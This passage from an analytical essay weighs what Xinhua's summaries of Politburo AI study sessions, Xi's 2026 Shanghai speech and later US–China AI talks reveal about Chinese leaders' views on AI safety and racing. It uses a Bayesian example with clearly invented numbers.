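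The contributor also objects to the adjective, though this matters much less than the difference between AI and AI safety. The Chinese text uses *guoji* ("international") rather than *quanqiu* ("global"). CSET translates the phrase as "international public good", while Xinhua's English version uses "global". An international good might go to some nations and not others, so a cynical reader could take Xi to be offering a good deal to countries that work with China. But Xi said in the same sentence that AI could benefit all of humanity, and the state's own translators evidently found "global" acceptable.

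The rest of the paragraph is largely about the Global South. Toner expected China to return to this theme often as the United States withdrew from international leadership. ChinaTalk's contributor thought the language vague enough to allow productive work with Washington, but saw it as partly competitive, because Xi had said earlier in the speech that China should keep the initiative in governance. Xi's call for "all parties" to coordinate could include the United States. The paragraph would be equally consistent with wanting talks with Washington or hoping to write the rules without it.

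There is more direct evidence that China is willing to talk. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI, with the United States and other countries, and in March 2025 Ambassador Xie called for US–China cooperation on AI governance. But Sheehan pointed out that Chinese officials also worry about being shut out of international rule-making, and that signing let them keep taking part in it. Singer and colleagues likewise suspected that the government backed the new safety association mainly to join global discussions. The association's name lists safety before development in English but after it in Chinese.

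### What advocates of dialogue did with the readout

In August 2025 Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, published an op-ed in Time titled *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* Tse was replying to Americans who ask why they should care about AI safety if China doesn't, and he cited the study session's description of AI's risks as "unprecedented". The readout suits this argument well because general worry among China's leaders is enough to refute the claim that they don't care.

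Tse also noted that regulators had removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market and that China had issued more national AI standards in half a year than in the previous three years combined. These figures show that the state actively regulates AI, but they are weaker evidence that it takes extreme risks seriously, since Tse's colleagues Wagner and Zhou had written that the existing rules dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias.

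Tse also called it a missed opportunity that the two governments had not met to discuss AI risks since May 2024. That argument depends on China wanting to meet, which Xi's words about risk do not establish. Tse had a better reason to think it did, because officials from both countries had hinted at a second round of talks.

A commenter on an online forum used the speech more loosely, under a link to ChinaTalk's analysis, *Xi Jinping's readout after an AI "study session"*. The commenter argued that the Chinese state seeks control above all, would therefore oppose anything that might destroy the country, and was not racing towards AGI. The argument about motives is reasonable, but governments sometimes take risks they would rather avoid when they fear falling behind. ChinaTalk's contributor was more cautious, calling the session "a continuation of ambiguity" about AGI. Xi had shown no special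 interest in AGI, but his plans to coordinate computing power and share data would also suit a push to build it.

In a blog post, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Miles Kodama, who co-wrote the paper on emergency preparedness, argued that requiring frontier safety policies would be a sensible way for China to carry out Xi's instructions. Under the policies he and his co-authors want, a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if its models reach specified dangerous capabilities. Kodama saw no practical obstacle to testing models for help with biological weapons, because China already makes companies test them against 31 categories of mostly content-related risk.

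Kodama did not expect Chinese speeches about safety to impress American leaders. None of China's leading AI companies had published a safety policy at the time, he wrote, and DeepSeek had released a recent model without any documented safety testing. He thought a binding law at least as strong as California's, which makes large developers publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, might help bring the United States back to negotiations. He treated Xi's April 2025 speech as an opening for reform, much as Chinese lawyers had treated the Politburo's sessions on law two decades earlier. This argument does not require Xi to have had catastrophe in mind.

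Singer and colleagues also thought progress might come without a formal agreement, if each country adopted similar safety practices for its own reasons. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024, after an international version appeared in Seoul that May. This kind of parallel progress depends more on whether Chinese leaders worry about AI than on whether they want to negotiate with Washington, and the readout is better evidence that they worry than that they want to negotiate.

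By 2026 some advocates of dialogue were arguing for it without citing the Politburo session. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) called on the two presidents to start official talks on AI risk. They cited the security concerns around Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and Sheehan's observation that a Chinese technical committee had published a realistic account of the vulnerabilities in Chinese models. Unlike Xi's two sentences on risk, that account gave American experts something specific to discuss with their Chinese counterparts.

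## How much the summaries can prove

People on both sides mostly quote the readouts accurately, but they seldom ask whether Xinhua would have published something different if their conclusion were false. A passage that fits a conclusion is still weak evidence for it if the passage would probably have appeared anyway. For example, Xi might have included the paragraph on risk even if China's leaders cared little about AI safety, and he might have mentioned chips even if they had no thought of racing the United States to AGI.

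### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that a government serious about AI safety has a 90% chance of including a paragraph on risk in a text like the 2025 readout. A government that isn't serious has a 70% chance, because such paragraphs are customary and easy to include. Out of 100 governments of each kind, 90 serious ones and 70 others would publish the paragraph, so 90 of the 160 publishers would be serious. Someone who started at even odds should, after seeing the paragraph, be about 56% confident that the government is serious.

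The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two chances, here 90 to 70, or about 1.3. A person who says "this is just what a worried government would write" has considered the 90 but not the 70, the chance that an unworried government would write the same thing.

A call for self-reliance is weaker evidence that a government is sprinting towards AGI. Suppose 95% of governments sprinting towards AGI would call for home-made chips, and so would 90% of governments that only wanted protection from foreign sanctions. Such a call would then raise the probability of a sprint from 50% to only 51%. These numbers are invented, as are those for the other cases in the table.

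| Evidence | Conclusion under test | Chance if true | Chance if false | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph on risk | Leaders are serious about AI safety | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Request for monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Leaders are serious about AI safety | 50% | 25% | 67% |
| Government blocks a leading Chinese model on safety grounds (hypothetical) | Leaders are serious about AI safety | 30% | 5% | 86% |
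| Call for self-reliance in chips | China is sprinting to AGI | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| No mention of AGI | China is sprinting to AGI | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| "Head start" and "competitive edge" | China wants to be among the leaders in AI | 90% | 30% | 75% |

Even a serious government probably wouldn't block a leading model in any given year, but blocking one would be much stronger evidence of seriousness than a paragraph in a readout, because a careless government would almost never do it. The last row shows that the readouts are decent evidence for a modest version of the race reading. They are weak evidence only when someone uses them to prove that China is sprinting to AGI.

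Readers can use other numbers. A reader who thinks a careless government would include the risk paragraph only 40% of the time should end at 69%. Disagreement over that 40% is useful because it is about what Chinese official texts normally say, which people can check.

The arithmetic may also explain why the 2025 readout changed so few minds. With the first row's figures, a sceptic who started at 20% would move only to 24%, and a believer who started at 80% would move only to 84%.

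### Stock phrases and new ones

A study session on another subject is the best check on how often Xi uses these phrases anyway. On 30 January 2026 the Politburo studied "future industries", a category that includes nuclear fusion and quantum computing. Xinhua's summary of that session contains nearly every theme that people quote from the AI readouts. In it, Xi spoke of seizing the high ground, securing the initiative and tackling "key core technologies". He also wanted to use the national system for mobilising resources, guard against risks, deepen international cooperation and work with other countries on standards and rules.

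Even the choice of AI as a topic is less striking given how often the Politburo studies technology. According to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026), roughly a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions have been about technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023.

The same comparison supports the other side on one point. For future industries, Xi asked officials only to "guard against related risks". The 2025 AI readout also listed technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so it went beyond the usual filler, even if the list's vocabulary came from emergency law. The list also gave officials specific things to build, and outsiders can later check whether they built them. The table therefore gives the list a better ratio than the paragraph as a whole.

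Repetition adds less evidence than it seems to. If the 2018 and 2025 passages on risk were independent, together they would raise a 50% probability to 62%. But whoever drafted the second text almost certainly had the first one to hand, and a copied sentence adds little new evidence.

Officials can also use a new phrase without committing to anything, as they did with "unprecedented" risks. The strongest evidence would be a decision to give up something the government wants, such as growth, a product launch or a lead over the United States, and neither readout contains one.

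### What an official summary leaves out

ChinaTalk notes that the party publishes only a condensed version of Xi's closing remarks from a session, not the lecture or the slides. Xinhua reports that the members held a discussion, but not what anyone said. Outsiders therefore can't know whether a member asked Zheng Nanning if AI could escape human control, or how soon China could overtake the United States.

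A later speech gives some idea of what such editing removes. Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, and this time state media published the whole speech. In *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he calls on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The official summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), is several long paragraphs but omits that sentence. It also omits his call for "extensive international cooperation". It keeps the part of the same sentence about helping the Global South, as well as the familiar formula about monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

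A different office wrote this summary, and the speech was public, so Xinhua's editors may work differently. Still, the summary left out the newest phrase on risk and kept the established one. An analyst who had only the summary might have concluded that Xi did not say "loss of control".

Something similar may have happened in January 2026. Rebecca Arcesati wrote in DigiChina's collection on the Shanghai speech that Xi had already raised loss of control at that month's Politburo session, in a discussion of future technologies generally. If she is right, Xinhua's summary of the session, which doesn't contain the phrase, left out what advocates of cooperation would most have liked to quote.

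A topic's absence from a readout is weak evidence either way. The lack of any mention of AGI counts slightly against the idea that China is sprinting to build it, but the omission of the armed forces means almost nothing, because the Politburo covers defence in other sessions.

The text is also harder to interpret because it has more than one audience. Talk of risk is less likely to be public relations when it is aimed at Chinese officials, which supports the cooperation reading. But Xinhua also published a full English version in 2025, so the text was meant for foreign readers too.

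Abiri acknowledges in a footnote that because Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, scholars have to infer intent from public messages and successive revisions of rules, which makes the record "more circumstantial" than the American one. He is less careful in his main text, where he writes that party leaders treat AI as "a zero-sum contest for national survival" and pare back any restraint that might slow deployment. That description fits the evidence less well than the footnote does, since neither readout mentions survival, and in the 2025 one Xi asked for more laws and said AI could benefit all humanity.

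### Do study sessions lead to policy?

If study sessions reliably came before action, a readout would be stronger evidence of coming action than its wording suggests. ChinaTalk's contributor gives two examples of action following a session. In 2021 the industry ministry quoted a 2019 session on blockchain in its guidelines for that technology. A July 2023 session on the governance of military affairs preceded a wave of purges, including the removal of nine generals that December.

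The blockchain case shows that officials cite Xi's remarks as an authority. But the guidelines took two years, and the ministry might have written much the same ones anyway. The military case is more dramatic but less useful for prediction, because a session on governance might have led a reader to expect tighter discipline, but hardly a purge on that scale.

Other cases give less reason to treat a study session as a sign of new policy. The 2018 AI session came fifteen months after the national AI plan, so it followed the main policy instead of announcing it. The Third Plenum of July 2024, a much more important meeting than any study session, promised to oversee AI safety, but the following spring ChinaTalk's contributor could find no substantive result beyond the new safety association.

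A handful of remembered cases can't establish how often a study session leads to new policy. The Politburo has held well over a hundred of these sessions, and the Chinese government makes so much policy that some will follow on almost any topic within two years. A fair test would count all the sessions and compare their subjects with similar ones that the Politburo did not study. ChinaTalk's contributor describes sessions as moments when existing policy crystallises, which fits the AI examples well.

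### What China did after April 2025

Conduct is a better test than wording, and by late 2026 there were nineteen months of it.

The first large step was about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for its AI Plus initiative, which aims to add AI to existing industries and services. In Shanghai, Xi mentioned the initiative alongside smart home devices and intelligent manufacturing. This supports the adoption reading, and a reader of the phrase "strongly oriented toward applications" would have expected it. It doesn't rule out a parallel effort to develop frontier AI.

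There is less evidence of action on safety rules. In July 2026 Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina's collection that China still focused on the safety of applications and imposed only "modest requirements on foundation models", the large general-purpose systems that applications run on. Xi was still calling for monitoring and emergency response systems, though by then he was addressing all countries. The session cannot have prompted the national emergency plan that covers AI incidents, because the plan dates from February 2025, before the session took place.

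Abiri writes that when China finalised its rules for generative AI in July 2023, it kept content controls, security assessments and the filing of algorithms, but dropped a blanket licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand that output be accurate. Beijing was already regulating AI while making room for growth, as Xi asked it to do in 2025. This supports the claim that the leadership wants AI under control, but gives little support to the claim that fear of catastrophe outranks growth.

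Like the emergency plan, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is awkward evidence because it was already active at the Paris summit in February 2025. Its leaders include scientists who speak plainly about extinction, such as Andrew Yao, who warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. In the spring of 2025, ChinaTalk's contributor saw it mostly as a talking shop for dealing with foreigners. Its existence shows that the state tolerates these views and finds them useful abroad, but the association would be much stronger evidence if it had the power to stop a Chinese company from releasing a model.

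#### The Shanghai speech

Xi's July 2026 speech is the strongest statement so far for the cooperation reading. He repeated the 2025 formula almost word for word and added a purpose missing from the readout, to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". This makes it somewhat more likely that he also had human control in mind in 2025, although much had changed in the fifteen months between.

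Even with the newer wording, Arcesati did not think it clear that China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, in the way that AI safety researchers do. An essay published a day earlier in the party's main theory journal had pointed to a broader idea of human control that included preserving human judgment. Lu thought Beijing had come to take the safety of foundation models more seriously as Chinese models approached the frontier, partly because a country that wants to lead has to show that it shares others' concerns. She left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

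Right after the line on human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably a reference to American export controls. He also celebrated the new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries had signed its founding agreement, according to the German broadcaster DW. The signatories included Russia, Brazil and ten African states. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China described the organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over global governance. The closing paragraph of the 2025 readout had promised help for the Global South and common rules. What followed largely matched that promise and did not yet include an overture to Washington.

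That month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, collected statements like these in a memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The memo opens with the Shanghai speech and cites neither study session. The omission is significant because few organisations have more reason to collect every encouraging statement by Xi. But MIRI may have preferred the newer speech, which contains nearly everything the 2025 readout had on risk and adds the phrase about loss of control.

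Having the full text doesn't stop writers from quoting only the parts that suit their arguments. MIRI stops quoting Xi just before the sentence on national security. MIRI and Abiri also quote different parts of a speech that Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, gave to the Security Council in July 2023. MIRI quotes his warning about AI becoming "a runaway wild horse", while Abiri quotes his complaint that "a certain developed country" was seeking "technological hegemony".

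#### Talks with Washington

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. That September the United States proposed a channel for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's Associated Press report *Bessent* (2026). Chinese state media said only that the two sides had discussed issues "relating to AI". Days later China's commerce ministry confirmed a first dialogue on AI, held as part of the regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two presidents then agreed in Washington to set up the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

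On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the governments also expected to compare how they review advanced models before deployment. A week later neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

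All this is far better evidence of Chinese willingness to talk than anything in the readouts, because it has a named partner and a definite task. It is poor evidence against the view that China is racing the United States, because China can compete hard and still want an incident channel, as the United States does. The United States proposed the channel, and it tightened China's access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. In the interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent also says that American labs must keep their lead.

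#### Export controls of its own

In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. They said they wanted to address the risk that AI technology might escape control or spread improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

Chinese companies could lose foreign business because of such controls, so if the controls take effect, they will be more informative than a speech. It is less clear what they would reveal, because a government might keep powerful AI in the country either to prevent misuse or to protect a commercial or military advantage. Arcesati had seen this problem in July, when the media were reporting only that restrictions might be coming, and the ministries' explanation is broad enough to fit both motives. The draft shows that Beijing considers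 AI too important to leave entirely to the market, which both readings already assumed.

### Is the race a Western story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of an AI race between the United States and China is mainly a Western one. The two readouts are roughly what one would expect if Chinese leaders had no race to AGI in mind. Xi does not mention AGI, a decisive victory or the United States, and he spends much of both texts on ordinary uses of AI. This support is modest, because a government that was racing to AGI might well publish the same text.

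The readouts count against any broader claim that Westerners invented the competition. The Chinese government set the goal of a first-mover advantage in 2017, and Xi spoke of seizing the high ground in 2018 and of gaining a head start in 2025. Abiri notes that Gao Wen, the Politburo's lecturer in 2018, wrote in the People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". However, these statements describe a long contest for technological strength, of the kind Xi also wants to win in fusion and quantum computing, rather than a race to build one decisive machine.

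Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore strongest when it is about AGI, and the diplomacy of 2026 is consistent with it. According to CBS News, the White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence", which Xi had used throughout his Shanghai speech two months earlier. If Xi started telling Chinese officials to get to superintelligence first, that would be new and specific enough to be strong evidence that China is racing to build it.
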